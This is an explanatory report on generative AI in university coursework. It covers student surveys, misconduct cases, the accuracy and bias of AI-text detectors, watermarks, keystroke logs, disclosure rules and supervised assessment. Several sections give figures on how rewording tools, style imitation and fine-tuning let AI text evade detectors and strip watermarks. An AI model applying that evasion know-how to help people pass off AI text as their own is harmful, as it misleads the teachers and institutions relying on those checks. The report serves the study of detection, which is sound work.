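A polling company questioned 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK in December 2025 for *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026). Ninety-four per cent had used generative AI to help with assessed work. This includes students who asked a chatbot to explain a concept, and some courses now encourage or require AI, so the figure doesn't measure cheating.

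| Use of AI for assessed work | Had done it | Considered it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarising an article | 49% | 50% |
| Generating text, then editing it before including it | 25% | 23% |
| Generating text, then editing it with a digital tool | 17% | 22% |
| Including AI-generated text directly | 12% | 15% |

The last three rows are the most likely to involve cheating, but students could choose several answers, so the percentages can't be added together. The question also didn't separate assignments that allowed AI text from those that banned it. Some of the 12 per cent who had included AI text directly may have followed their instructions, while other students may have broken the rules and not admitted it. The trend is clearer than the level, as the figure was 3 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025.

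Recent surveys suggest that about two-thirds of students in the United States regularly use AI for schoolwork, according to The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026). The article describes companies that use social media to promote tools for tricking teachers and detectors. Their marketing is a sign of demand for undetected AI text, but such tools need not imitate the customer's own style. The British survey had no question about whether students had given a model their old essays. Klein wrote in 2023 that nobody knew how many did, and there still seems to be no good estimate.

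### Misconduct cases

No documented misconduct case appears to have depended on a student's imitation of their own style. In the closest case, Haishan Yang, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, submitted homework containing a leftover instruction to make the text more casual, like a foreign student's writing, and not like AI. The instruction described a type of writer rather than Yang himself. Yang said he had used AI to check his English but not to generate answers, and the university gave him a warning, Gizmodo reported. The university later expelled him over a separate accusation about essays in a remote exam, which he denied and challenged in court, according to TechSpot.

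Other cases rested on different evidence. At the University of Toronto, staff became suspicious because a student's answers seemed to be about a different article from the one the class was assigned. The University of Twente's exam board relied on software scores and missing references to AI, though the student denied using ChatGPT to create content (U-Today, *How an exam fraud case turned a UT student's life upside down*). In a case from the OIA, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, a student admitted in an oral exam to using AI for a dissertation (OIA, *AI and academic misconduct*, 2025).

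The absence of a case is weak evidence of how common such imitation is. A student whose imitation works never comes before a panel, and if the panel already has a confession or an instruction left in the text, it doesn't need to consider whose style the essay was in.

Comparing styles has contributed to at least one finding of misconduct that was later reversed. OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* describes an autistic student whose university suspected the student of using AI in an essay. The disciplinary panel compared the essay with other examples of the student's work and gave it a mark of zero. The OIA upheld the student's complaint, partly because the university had not shared some of this evidence, so the student had no fair chance to explain the differences. The panel had also failed to consider the student's planning notes properly. The university then reconsidered the case and decided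 there had been no misconduct.

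## Detecting AI-written coursework

A university that suspects a student of submitting AI-written work can run the text through an AI-text detector, compare it with the student's earlier work, look for a watermark left by the model, or examine records of the writing process. A student who has a model imitate their own style is mainly trying to defeat the comparison with earlier work, but imitation also makes detectors less reliable. Imitation has little effect on watermarks and writing records, which do not depend on style.

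### How AI-text detectors work

*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) describes the usual detection method. Hao works at ETS, the American organisation that runs the GRE and TOEFL tests.

1. Developers collect essays by people and essays by language models.
2. A program learns what distinguishes the two groups. Some developers choose the features themselves, such as perplexity. Others let a neural network find its own, which tends to be slightly more accurate but makes the results very hard to explain.
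3. The program gives each new essay a score.
4. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the detector reports the essay as AI-written. A higher threshold protects more honest students but misses more AI text.

Teachers can easily misread a detector's score. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that "98% AI-generated" might mean the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks like AI. At best, a detector shows that the wording resembles a model's. It can't show whose ideas the essay contains or whether the course allowed help with the wording. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that plagiarism software can show a teacher the copied source, but a detector gives the teacher nothing comparable to check.

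ETS has a partial solution for exams with a few fixed questions. It generates many AI answers to each question, for example 200, and searches candidates' essays for passages that overlap with them. A person can then read and judge those passages. This would not work for ordinary coursework, where the questions vary too much.

### How often detectors are wrong

Four recent studies tested commercial detectors on texts that people almost certainly wrote without AI. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 passages from before 2020, including reviews, news articles and extracts from novels. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used essays submitted to an American master's programme from 2020 to 2022. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used academic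 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Epoch AI used 495 passages by published authors. The table gives the false positive rates.

| Genuine texts | GPTZero | Pangram | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed passages (Jabarian and Imas) | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Admissions essays (Isley and colleagues) | 0.1–0.3% | 0.0–0.1% | not tested |
| Article abstracts (Karr and colleagues) | 0% | 0% | not tested |
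| Published authors (Epoch AI) | 0% | 0% | 4% |

These low rates don't apply to every detector. Jabarian and Imas tested a free one that, at a middling threshold, wrongly flagged 95 per cent of the human-written passages. None of the four studies used ordinary coursework or tested the detector made by Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities use.

The rates are also per text, and a student submits many. Applicants to the master's programme wrote at least five essays each, and between 0.5 and 1.4 per cent of them, depending on the year, had at least one essay wrongly flagged by GPTZero. Some detectors can also label a text "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI. When Isley and colleagues also counted Pangram's "mixed" labels as accusations, the share of applicants wrongly flagged rose to between 6 and 12 per cent.

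The next table shows how often the same detectors missed AI text. To produce the imitations, Epoch AI gave three models five passages by each author. The last two rows cover commercial tools that reword AI text to make it look human.

| AI-written texts | GPTZero missed | Pangram missed | Originality.ai missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request (Epoch AI) | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation of an author (Epoch AI) | 11% | 10% | 18% |
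| Reworded by one tool (Jabarian and Imas) | about 50% or more in most genres | few | about 5% of longer texts, up to 21% of shorter ones |
| Reworded by another tool (Karr and colleagues) | 96% | 97–99% | not tested |

The detectors missed 24 to 29 per cent of the imitations of scientific writing, but only 1 to 5 per cent of the imitations of fiction. Much coursework is probably closer to scientific writing than to fiction. Fine-tuning can make AI text even harder to detect. The detector Pangram caught only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned literary imitations in a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues.

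The two studies of rewording reach opposite conclusions about Pangram. They used different rewording tools, kinds of text and versions of the detector, so success against one tool is weak evidence of success against another. Pangram says it has internal models that catch nearly all reworded text, but it does not release them because they also flag more human writing.

Karr and colleagues also had a model revise the authors' own abstracts. Pangram flagged 64 to 80 per cent of the results and GPTZero 38 to 49 per cent. Karr and colleagues conclude that students who honestly use AI for editing run a greater risk of punishment than cheats who use a rewording tool. However, the researchers asked the model to improve the prose, not just correct the grammar, so the flags were arguably correct, because AI had chosen some of the wording. The result is a serious problem for universities that allow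 such editing, but less so for those that ban it.

### Writers of English as a second language

In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by Chinese students. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 per cent of these essays as AI-written, compared with 5.1 per cent of essays by American eighth-graders. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays. A small vocabulary makes a writer's next word easier to predict, and several of these detectors treated predictable text as a sign of AI. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false positive rate fell to 11.6 per cent.

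Later tests found less bias. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) ran the same essays through Plagramme, a commercial detector available in 2025. It wrongly flagged 23.1 per cent of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Its scores had almost no relation to how predictable the text was, so the 2023 explanation does not seem to apply to it. They also tested Plagramme and two detectors of their own on Czech texts and found no consistent bias against learners. Learners' grammatical mistakes made their Czech less predictable, which outweighed the effect of a smaller vocabulary.

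Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. But these were applicants to a competitive master's programme, who probably write better English than many first-year students. Turnitin has reported that its detector was less fair to non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. The 61 per cent figure is therefore out of date, but Plagramme's 23 per cent is a good reason for a university to test its detector on its own students' writing.

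### An example with 10,000 essays

Suppose students submit 10,000 essays, AI wrote 1,000 of them, and a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 9,000 genuine ones, which is 90 essays.

| AI essays the detector catches | AI essays flagged | Genuine essays flagged | Genuine share of all flagged essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 30%, because of imitation | 300 | 90 | 23% |
| 4%, because of a rewording tool | 40 | 90 | 69% |

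Every row has 90 honest students among those flagged, but imitation makes them a larger share of the group because more cheats go undetected. This base-rate effect is milder than with email because AI essays are much more common than fraudulent emails.

The 30 per cent detection rate in the second row is lower than in Epoch AI's results for prompted imitation and higher than in the results for fine-tuned models. The false positive rate matters just as much. At 0.1 per cent, the detector would flag nine genuine essays instead of 90, and genuine essays would make up 3 per cent of those flagged in the second row.

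Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution decide what false positive rate it can tolerate, then set the detector's threshold to stay below it. With a limit of 0.5 per cent, at most about 45 honest students in this example would be wrongly suspected. Of the detectors they tested, only Pangram could meet a limit this strict without missing many more AI texts.

### Comparison with the student's earlier work

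A comparison with earlier work can show that an essay departs from the student's habits. The program that Oliveira and colleagues tested at the University of Melbourne does this in three steps:

1. It builds a profile of the student's known texts from features such as short runs of characters, function words, word lengths and grammatical patterns.
2. It measures how far the new text differs from the profile on each feature.
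3. It weighs these differences to decide whether the same person wrote both. The researchers chose a simple formula for this step so that a teacher could see which features mattered.

The program correctly rejected 61 per cent of GPT-4's ordinary short answers and 74 per cent of those imitating the student. For longer software engineering reports, the figures were 79 and 80 per cent. Imitation did not help GPT-4 avoid detection, and seems to have made its short answers easier to catch. GPT-4 had only one sample of the student's writing each time, and may have exaggerated whatever stood out in it. A model with more samples might do better, as the models in Jemama and Kumar's experiment did with two paragraphs instead of one.

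The more serious problem is false accusations. Oliveira and colleagues do not state how often the program rejected students' genuine work, but their other scores imply a rate of roughly one in seven for the short answers and one in five for the reports. The program can also mistake subject matter for style. In a separate test on essays by Swedish students, one of its most influential features was the letters "nur", apparently because one essay discussed a poem about a nurse.

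Even if an essay's style does differ from that of the student's earlier work, this doesn't show that AI wrote it, since a friend may have written it or the student's style may have changed. A match is weak evidence that the student wrote the essay if a model could have imitated their style.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model puts into its text so that someone can recognise it later. SynthID-Text, which Google uses, works roughly like this:

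1. Before writing each word, the model draws several candidates from the words it considers likely.
2. A secret key, combined with the last few words of the text, gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1 that looks random.
3. The program pairs off the candidates and keeps the one with the higher score in each pair, choosing at random if they are equal. It repeats this with new scores until one word is left.
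4. To check a text, a program with the same key recalculates the scores. About half of them are 1 in ordinary text, but more than half in watermarked text.

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. In a simplified example, each word scores 0 or 1, and an ordinary text of 400 words totals about 200, with a standard deviation of 10. A watermarked text that totals 240 is four standard deviations above average, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. In a text of 50 words, the same proportion gives a total of 30 instead of 25. That is only about 1.4 standard deviations above average, and many ordinary texts would score as high.

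Asking the model to imitate a student does not remove the watermark, because the model still chooses among likely words in the same way. Rewording the text damages the watermark much more, because it replaces those words. *SAMark* (2026), which proposes a rival watermark, reports that a SynthID detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent recognised nearly all unaltered texts but fewer than 60 per cent of reworded ones.

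*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) found much worse results with an open-source version of SynthID. Before any rewording, the detector recognised only about 20 per cent of the watermarked texts, and its false positive rate was 5.4 per cent. Rewording then removed the watermark from 58 of the 59 texts the detector had recognised. The large difference between the two studies on untouched text suggests that accuracy depends heavily on the settings, so a university would need error rates for the exact version it used.

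A watermark can be good evidence that a particular company's model produced some of the text. The absence of one proves very little, as Hao notes, because the student may have used a model that doesn't add watermarks or reworded the text. A watermark also doesn't show how the student used the model, since it could appear both in an essay that AI wrote from start to finish and in one that the student developed with a model's help.

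### Drafts and keystrokes

Writing records show how a text came into being. They range from a folder of drafts to a log of every keystroke. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, tested whether such logs could reveal that a writer had pasted in a whole AI text:

1. Software records when the writer adds or deletes text, and how much.
2. A program groups the additions into bursts, separated by pauses of at least two seconds.
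3. It looks for a combination of signs, such as one enormous burst followed by a long period of light editing.

One study tested a program for detecting pasted AI text on logs of 1,447 sessions in which people wrote stories and essays with optional suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model. No public data showed people pasting in entire AI texts, so the study also used 400 simulated sessions of this kind. The largest burst of text was typically about 1,480 characters in the simulated sessions and about 170 to 240 in the real ones, though 1.7 per cent of the real sessions had a burst of more than 511 characters. The program caught nearly all the simulated sessions and wrongly flagged only one real session.

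The program was much worse at distinguishing writers who had accepted several AI suggestions from those who had accepted few or none. Davalos and Zhang see this as an advantage where courses allow such help. But writers kept 93 per cent of the AI text they accepted, so someone could build much of an essay from suggestions without the log looking unusual.

Even a perfect imitation of the student's style doesn't defeat this method, because the text still appears as one large block when the student pastes it in. Rewording the text beforehand doesn't change that. Retyping it can defeat measures based only on timing, although earlier research distinguished copying from composing with 99 per cent accuracy, partly because people who copy make few revisions. ETS researchers have also studied typing patterns as a way to identify the person at the keyboard, using 3,110 pairs of essays by repeat test-takers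 (*Test Security in Remote Testing Age*, 2024).

Honest students can also produce suspicious logs, for example by pasting in a large block of text that they drafted in another program, dictated or wrote offline. Davalos and Zhang say that a flag should start a conversation in which student and teacher look at the same record, and should never be treated as proof of misconduct.

### The accusations at Australian Catholic University

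*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), a report for the Australian broadcaster ABC, describes what can happen after a detector flags an essay. According to internal documents, Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated" but would not say how many students it had wrongly accused.

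One of those students, Madeleine, was 22, on her final nursing placement and applying for jobs when the accusation arrived by email. ACU took six months to clear her, during which her transcript was marked "results withheld". She believes this was partly why she did not get a graduate position.

Turnitin's detector attributed 84 per cent of an essay by a paramedic student at Australian Catholic University (ACU) to AI. When the student asked for more evidence, ACU sent another copy of the essay without the highlighting. The student responded with dozens of pages of evidence, and ACU eventually dropped the case. In emails seen by the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, ACU staff asked students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has since ended.

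ACU said it had immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's report was the only evidence. The ABC's documents indicate that ACU regularly relied on the report alone, which Turnitin warns against. ACU also said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. That figure doesn't show how many of the accused were innocent, because it includes other kinds of misconduct, and a university may dismiss a case for lack of proof.

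ACU switched off the detector on 17 March 2025, initially as a pilot (ACU, 2025). By then it had known about problems with the tool for more than a year. Staff could still report suspected AI use if they had other evidence, and students were still complaining of accusations in September. One said they had been accused of using AI to create someone's heart rate.

### One piece of evidence, or none

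According to *AIDetection* (2025), Vanderbilt University and the University of Michigan advise staff not to use AI detectors to prove cheating, and other institutions have banned them. The University of Melbourne, however, has used Turnitin's detector, and ETS develops detectors for its own tests. Turnitin recommends further scrutiny and human judgement before a university acts on a result.

The main argument for detectors is that the best ones are now more accurate than people. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each. About 70 per cent of the time, the officers would rate an essay that GPTZero had classified as AI-written as more likely to be AI than one it had classified as human. GPTZero's classifications may be wrong, but its low error rates in other tests suggest that most of the disagreements were the officers' mistakes. Teachers at a university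 that bans detectors still suspect some students of using AI, and nobody has measured how often each teacher is wrong.

Opponents can reply that a detector's errors are harder to challenge than a teacher's. A teacher can explain what seemed odd about an essay, and the student can respond, but a detector's percentage comes with no reasons for the student to answer. Detectors also tend to catch careless cheats and miss those who use imitation or rewording tools. If a university needs other evidence to prove misconduct anyway, the detector may seem unnecessary.

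Other evidence helps most when it is independent of the detector. A teacher's feeling that an essay is too smooth adds little, because the detector may be responding to the same smoothness. A log that shows a large block of pasted text is more independent. In the example with 10,000 essays, the odds that a flagged student cheated were 300 to 90, or about 3.3 to 1, when the detector caught 30 per cent of AI essays. Suppose that 97 per cent of cheats paste in a large block, but that a third of honest students do so too because they draft elsewhere:

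3.3 × (0.97 ÷ 0.33) ≈ 10

The odds are now about 10 to 1, so about one in 11 students with both signs would still be innocent. Karr and colleagues recommend also looking at drafts, disclosed AI use and the student's own explanation of the work. An oral examination or other supervised assessment could provide further evidence.

A detector can still help a university decide which students to question, but whether that is fair depends on how the university treats them. The University of Melbourne's student union, UMSU, reports that one student's hearing there lasted about five minutes and consisted of a single question. The university dropped the allegation the following week. A false alarm handled this way does less harm than one at a university that withholds results for six months.

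## Disclosure rules and supervised assessment in universities

Universities can avoid some of the work of determining who wrote an essay after it is submitted by supervising students while they write or requiring them to declare how they used AI. Supervised exams without computers prevent students from using AI to write, including to imitate their own style. Declarations depend on students reporting their AI use honestly.

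### Sydney's two lanes

The University of Sydney divides its assessments into two kinds, or "lanes". The table draws on the university's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* and a set of its slides.

| | Secure assessment (lane 1) | Open assessment (lane 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Certifying what students have learned | Helping students learn |
| Conditions | Supervised, in person | Unsupervised |
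| Planned mainly for | The whole degree | Each unit of study |
| AI | The examiner can allow, restrict or ban it | Students may use it, and teachers may not restrict it |

The rule against restricting AI in open assessments is unusual. A lecturer can't set a take-home essay and ban AI, or allow it only for correcting grammar, because the university has no reliable way to enforce such a limit. The University of Sydney's *The reality of assessment in the age of generative AI* calls this assessment model "deliberately binary". A student therefore gains little by having AI imitate their style in an open essay, since there is no ban to evade.

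The University of Sydney's policy paper *Education in the age of AI* (August 2026) argues that essays used to be fair evidence of ability because they took sustained effort by the student, but a good essay may now show only that the student had access to a good model. Marks for AI-assisted work can rise while students learn less. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) cites a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students in Türkiye. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 48 per cent higher than the control group in practice, but about 17 per cent lower in an exam without it. Students who had a version designed as a tutor also did better in practice, and did no worse than the control group in the exam.

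The two-lane approach dates from 2023. A University of Sydney staff page describes a rollout by semester, starting with the second semester of 2025. The slides list 13 types of secure assessment and 16 types of open assessment. Curtin University's *GenAI Guidance for Curtin Educators in 2026* also describes a two-lane approach.

The August paper proposes using secure assessment "only where necessary". Students would take it mainly at "progression points", where they show key abilities before moving on to harder work, and before graduating. Some early units could be graded pass or fail. The university expects this to reduce staff and student workloads, but the paper's chapter on assessment gives no figures to support that.

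Supervised exams may cause more students to fail. Ansari describes a compulsory undergraduate course that replaced a take-home exam, in which students could use AI, with a supervised one. The failure rate rose to 18.4 per cent in 2025, from between 2 and 6 per cent in each of the previous four years. The content and the examiner stayed the same, so some students may have passed the take-home exam despite knowing little. However, other things changed at the same time, and students may have been unused to the new format.

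### What Australia's regulator advises

TEQSA, the regulator of Australian higher education, published its principles in TEQSA's *Assessment reform for the age of artificial intelligence* (2023), which recommends combining several kinds of assessment. It later commissioned more practical guidance. Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025), in *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, write that detecting AI use with certainty is "all but impossible". They also warn that allowing students to use AI for part of an unsupervised task usually means, in effect, allowing it for the whole task. They describe three ways of organising secure assessment:

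- **Across the whole degree.** This needs the fewest supervised tasks, but teachers have to coordinate closely, and it is hard to do in degrees where students choose from many units.
- **In every unit.** Students must pass a secure task to pass the unit. Universities can introduce this quickly, but it creates a lot of supervision, and every coordinator has to know how to make a task secure.
- **A mixture.** Teachers coordinate assessment across some groups of units and secure the rest one by one. This suits large, complex degrees but can confuse students.

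Lodge and colleagues regard the first as the most comprehensive response, and Sydney is moving in that direction. One of the eight authors, Danny Liu, works at Sydney, so their view is not independent support for the university's policy.

The guidance is not binding, but Australian universities are legally required to show that their students have achieved the stated learning outcomes. TEQSA, the regulator, said in *Navigating assessment and integrity in the age of AI* (2025) that it would increasingly consider how universities manage the risk from AI when deciding on their registration and course accreditation.

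Online degrees are the hardest case for supervised assessment, since their students may live far from any exam room. Lodge and colleagues say these degrees need careful review, partly because of deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video). The University of Sydney counts online oral exams among the formats at risk from AI.

### What students have to declare

Most universities still limit the use of AI in unsupervised work, although Sydney has given up doing so. Ansari examined 55 policy documents, nearly half of them British, and found that 24 permit AI within limits and only four ban it by default. Many of these policies rely on students to declare how they used AI.

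On the simplest disclosure form, students state whether they used AI and whether they followed the rules. On others, according to Kohli's *Disclosure or Disarray?*, they state which tools they used, what they typed into them, how they edited the output and whether they checked it. The University of Cambridge's *Template declaration of the use of generative artificial intelligence* warns that presenting unacknowledged AI content as one's own is misconduct unless otherwise stated in the assignment.

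A yes-or-no question can't distinguish a student who checked their spelling from one who had AI write the whole essay. Micallef and Petrovska (2026), in *Structuring Transparency*, propose a more detailed form for written work, with six categories:

- planning and structure;
- generating text;
- research and analysis;
- revision and polish;
- visual content;
- evaluation and feedback.

For each category on the form, students state whether their use was minor, moderate or extensive, and give example prompts. No category covers having a model imitate the student's own style. A student who did this might honestly tick "revision and polish" for rephrasing sentences, and only the example prompts would show that they had given the model their old essays. Micallef and Petrovska have not yet tested whether the form makes students more honest.

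### How many students declare their use

Chahna Gonsalves studied a compulsory AI declaration on coursework cover sheets at King's Business School in London. Micallef and Petrovska report that 74 per cent of students did not complete it, whereas Kohli, who interviewed Gonsalves, reports that 74 per cent of AI users did not declare their use. If the figure covers all students, it shows that the form failed to collect information, but it does not measure how many students concealed their use of AI, because some who left the form blank may not have used AI.

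The students Gonsalves interviewed gave several reasons for not declaring AI use: fear of the consequences, unclear guidelines, uneven enforcement and the influence of other students. Some felt that filling in the form was like admitting to plagiarism. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use* (2026) reports similar worries from its interviews. One student thought that after a declaration "the teacher might check your assignment more carefully".

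Students may disclose much more AI use when asked a second time. Hoang, Schulte and Horozoglu (2025), in *AI Use in Assessment in Management Courses*, analysed declarations by 219 students on a course at the London School of Economics. At first, 37 (17 per cent) said they had used AI. In a second survey, another 55 changed their answer from no to yes, bringing the total to 42 per cent. Some may have hidden their use at first, while others may not have counted tools such as Grammarly as AI. The true share could be higher still.

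Confusing rules can also produce false declarations. In *Trained to stop learning* (2026), a report by the British higher education website Wonkhe, a postgraduate says tutors gave conflicting advice about AI, and students then had to sign a statement that they had not used it. "It seems you guys want us to lie to you," the student said. The report claims that declarations catch none of the heavy users, but its evidence is weak because it only presumes that these users are the least likely to be honest.

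### The trust penalty

Students have some reason to fear that honesty will count against them. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found in a series of experiments that people trusted others less after learning that they had used AI. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives three examples:

- students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading;
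- investors' trust in a company fell by 18 per cent when its advertisements disclosed AI use;
- clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20 per cent.

Disclosing AI use reduced trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and different wording did not prevent this. People who often used AI themselves reacted the same way. Being exposed by someone else reduced trust even more, according to the researchers' summary for the University of Arizona. They do not know whether this loss of trust will shrink as AI use becomes more normal.

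None of the three examples involves a teacher marking an essay. The closest evidence is the experiment by Isley and colleagues, in which admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they believed AI had written. However, the programme had banned AI, and applicants had not declared using it; the officers only suspected it. They may therefore have been reacting to a broken rule. In the LSE course, students who declared AI use did not get significantly different grades from the others. This is mildly reassuring, but AI help could have raised some marks and hidden a penalty for declaring it.

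The size of the penalty for disclosing AI use may depend on what the person says AI did. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) describes an experiment in which six AI models reviewed 150 research papers with different statements about AI use. None gave significantly lower ratings when the statement mentioned help with writing, coding or research, but all gave lower ratings on average when it said that AI had done all the work. Human markers could behave differently. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) also found that not every kind of disclosure reduced trust among readers of news articles.

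### Why honesty may not pay, and why some students are honest anyway

A student who cares only about marks would compare two costs. Suppose that an honest declaration would lower the mark by 3 points because the marker thinks less of the essay. A false declaration would cost nothing unless the university proved it, in which case the student would lose all 60 points that the essay would have earned. If p is the chance of proof, lying is cheaper when:

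p × 60 < 3, which means p < 5%

In the test at the University of Reading, markers flagged about 6 per cent of the AI submissions, and a flag is not proof. Newton (2025) notes that even markers who suspect AI text are not confident about taking the matter further. Declaration rules therefore give the most cynical students a reason to lie, while honest students bear any penalty. *Evaluation in the Age of AI* (2026) calls this the "Disclosure Trap".

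Students may overestimate the risk, which would make them more honest than the calculation suggests. In a survey reported in Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’*, 66 per cent of students thought a university would probably catch someone who submitted work created entirely by AI, though only 24 per cent thought this very likely.

Defenders of declarations can also reply that many students do not calculate like this. In Wonkhe's survey of 1,055 British students, ethics and the value of learning influenced decisions about AI far more than the risk of detection. In a separate survey of more than 6,000 students, 67 per cent of AI users said they would not use it for an assessment if told not to, according to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026). People tend to overstate their own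 honesty in surveys, but some of these students probably do want to know the rule and follow it. With a declaration, they know what the university expects and are less likely to break the rules by accident.

Jeannie Marie Paterson of the University of Melbourne told Kohli that disclosure gives lecturers some idea of how students use AI and prompts students to think about that use. She argues that universities should not punish students solely for what they declare, since that would give an advantage to those who stay silent. Loughborough University's *Disclosure Will Fail If AI Use Feels Like Confession* (2026) adds that teachers need to explain concretely what each assignment permits.

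This is a good reason to use declarations for teaching, but it doesn't make them evidence of who wrote an essay. They work best where students risk little by being honest, as in Sydney's open assessments. But an article in Times Higher Education argues that universities with both secure and open assessments gain little from declarations, because the secure assessments already protect academic integrity.

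### Permission scales, oral exams and handwritten exams

A permission scale sets how much AI students may use in a particular assignment. The best-known, the AI Assessment Scale, has five levels, from "No AI" to "AI Exploration". Of the 55 documents in Ansari's sample, 31 define such categories. The table compares a scale for unsupervised work with two kinds of supervised assessment.

| | Permission scale | Oral exam | Handwritten exam |
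|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty about who did the work | Low | High for the spoken answers, lower for any essay under discussion | High, if staff check identities and keep devices out |
| Staff workload | Low, unless staff check compliance | High, and rises with every student | Moderate: rooms, supervisors and marking |
| Accessibility | Good for most students, if they all have the same tools | Difficult for some anxious, disabled or second-language speakers | Difficult for people who write slowly by hand or need assistive software |
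| What it fails to test | What the student can do alone | Sustained writing | Research, revision and use of AI |

Scales can give teachers and students a shared vocabulary, but they don't show whether anyone kept to the limit. Guy Curtis, a critic of the two-lane model, argues that universities need a third lane in which students may use AI within limits. As Ansari describes it, Curtis would enforce those limits with several kinds of evidence, including imperfect detectors. Ansari replies that a limit on unsupervised work is secure only with an oral or supervised check. Curtis has a point that some skills are best learned with limited help from AI. But Ansari's objection is stronger if the mark is meant to certify the student's own ability, especially when a model can imitate the student's style.

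An oral exam can show whether a student understands an essay, and a convincing style does not help them answer questions about it. It does not prove that the student wrote the essay, since someone could study an AI-written text well enough to explain it. An honest student may also do badly. In Wonkhe's survey, 38 per cent of students said they sometimes submitted work they couldn't fully explain without going back to their sources. Ansari adds that examiners need to plan their questions and ask them consistently, or the results will be hard to compare.

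Giving each of 300 students a 15-minute oral would add 75 hours of work, not counting preparation or a second examiner. Questioning a random tenth of them would take 7.5 hours. If the orals led to proof against 60 per cent of the questioned students who had lied about their essays, a liar's overall chance of being caught would be 6 per cent, just above the 5 per cent in the earlier example. The 60 per cent figure is only an assumption, and real orals might do much worse.

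Some students find oral assessments distressing. A mature student told Wonkhe's researchers that an interview-style assessment had upset many classmates and hadn't reflected what the student knew. Ansari suggests a supervised written task or a live demonstration for students who can't fairly show their ability by speaking.

Handwritten exams are useful mainly because they keep computers out of the room. A supervised computer without access to a model would be similarly secure and easier for many students. However, Ansari cites older research on contract cheating which found that even supervised exams are not a complete safeguard. Students in Wonkhe's focus groups also said that timed, closed-book exams test memory rather than understanding.

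A supervised assessment can change how students use AI in the weeks before it. A biomedical science student told Wonkhe that before an exam she would have AI explain the material, argue with it and have it quiz her until she could manage alone, whereas for coursework she just wanted help to finish. This evidence comes from a few students' accounts of their own behaviour, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

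### Whether supervision narrows what universities can assess

A history student learns to search archives, change their mind and rewrite a chapter over several months, and a two-hour exam can test little of this. Lodge and colleagues warn that universities may return to timed exams, which could reduce the variety of assessment and worsen inequalities. The essay *The off-ramp* argues that the two-lane approach will roll back inclusive education, because only the secure assessments will count as evidence that a student deserves the degree.

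Supporters reply that a secure assessment can be a practical demonstration, a task in class or a conversation about a long project instead of an exam. Sydney would also hold secure assessments at only a few points in the degree and leave most assessments open. Students could still spend months on a dissertation with any tools they liked, then defend their choices in person.

This only partly answers the objection. A defence shows that the student understands the dissertation, but not that they could have written it without AI. If a department wants to certify that ability too, it needs to supervise students as they research, draft and revise over several sessions, which would cost much more than a single exam. It also has to provide adjustments for disabled students at each session. Without them, it would be more certain who wrote the work but would judge some of those students less accurately.

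## What the law says about text written in another person's name

Iofinova and colleagues warn that anyone can now train a model to imitate a private person. They argue that people whose writing style is copied have little legal recourse, because rules on deepfakes mostly cover images, audio and video. They are mostly right about deepfake rules, but older laws that don't mention AI already cover much of the harm.

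An invented example helps test the claim. Somebody has a model write an email in the name and style of Ruth, a living newspaper columnist. In it, "Ruth" complains that newspapers pay writers badly and asks an old friend to lend her £2,000. Later, a humour website publishes the same text as a joke, and a news website publishes it under Ruth's name as an opinion piece. Ruth did not consent to the email or to either publication.

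### Fraud and identity offences

Sending the email is a crime in most countries, whether a person or a model wrote it. In England and Wales, a person commits fraud under the Fraud Act 2006 by dishonestly making a false representation, such as claiming to be Ruth, in order to gain money or property or cause someone else to lose it. The sender is guilty even if the friend recognises the fake and pays nothing, and can go to prison for up to ten years. The American wire fraud statute also covers schemes to obtain money by false pretences through electronic messages.

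Fraud law mainly protects the friend, while identity offences do more to protect Ruth. Since 2011, California has made it a crime to "credibly" impersonate a real person online, without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. An impersonation is credible if another person reasonably believed it or would reasonably have believed it. A good imitation of Ruth's style could help prove this, but the law doesn't require one. Ruth could also sue the sender for any damage she suffered.

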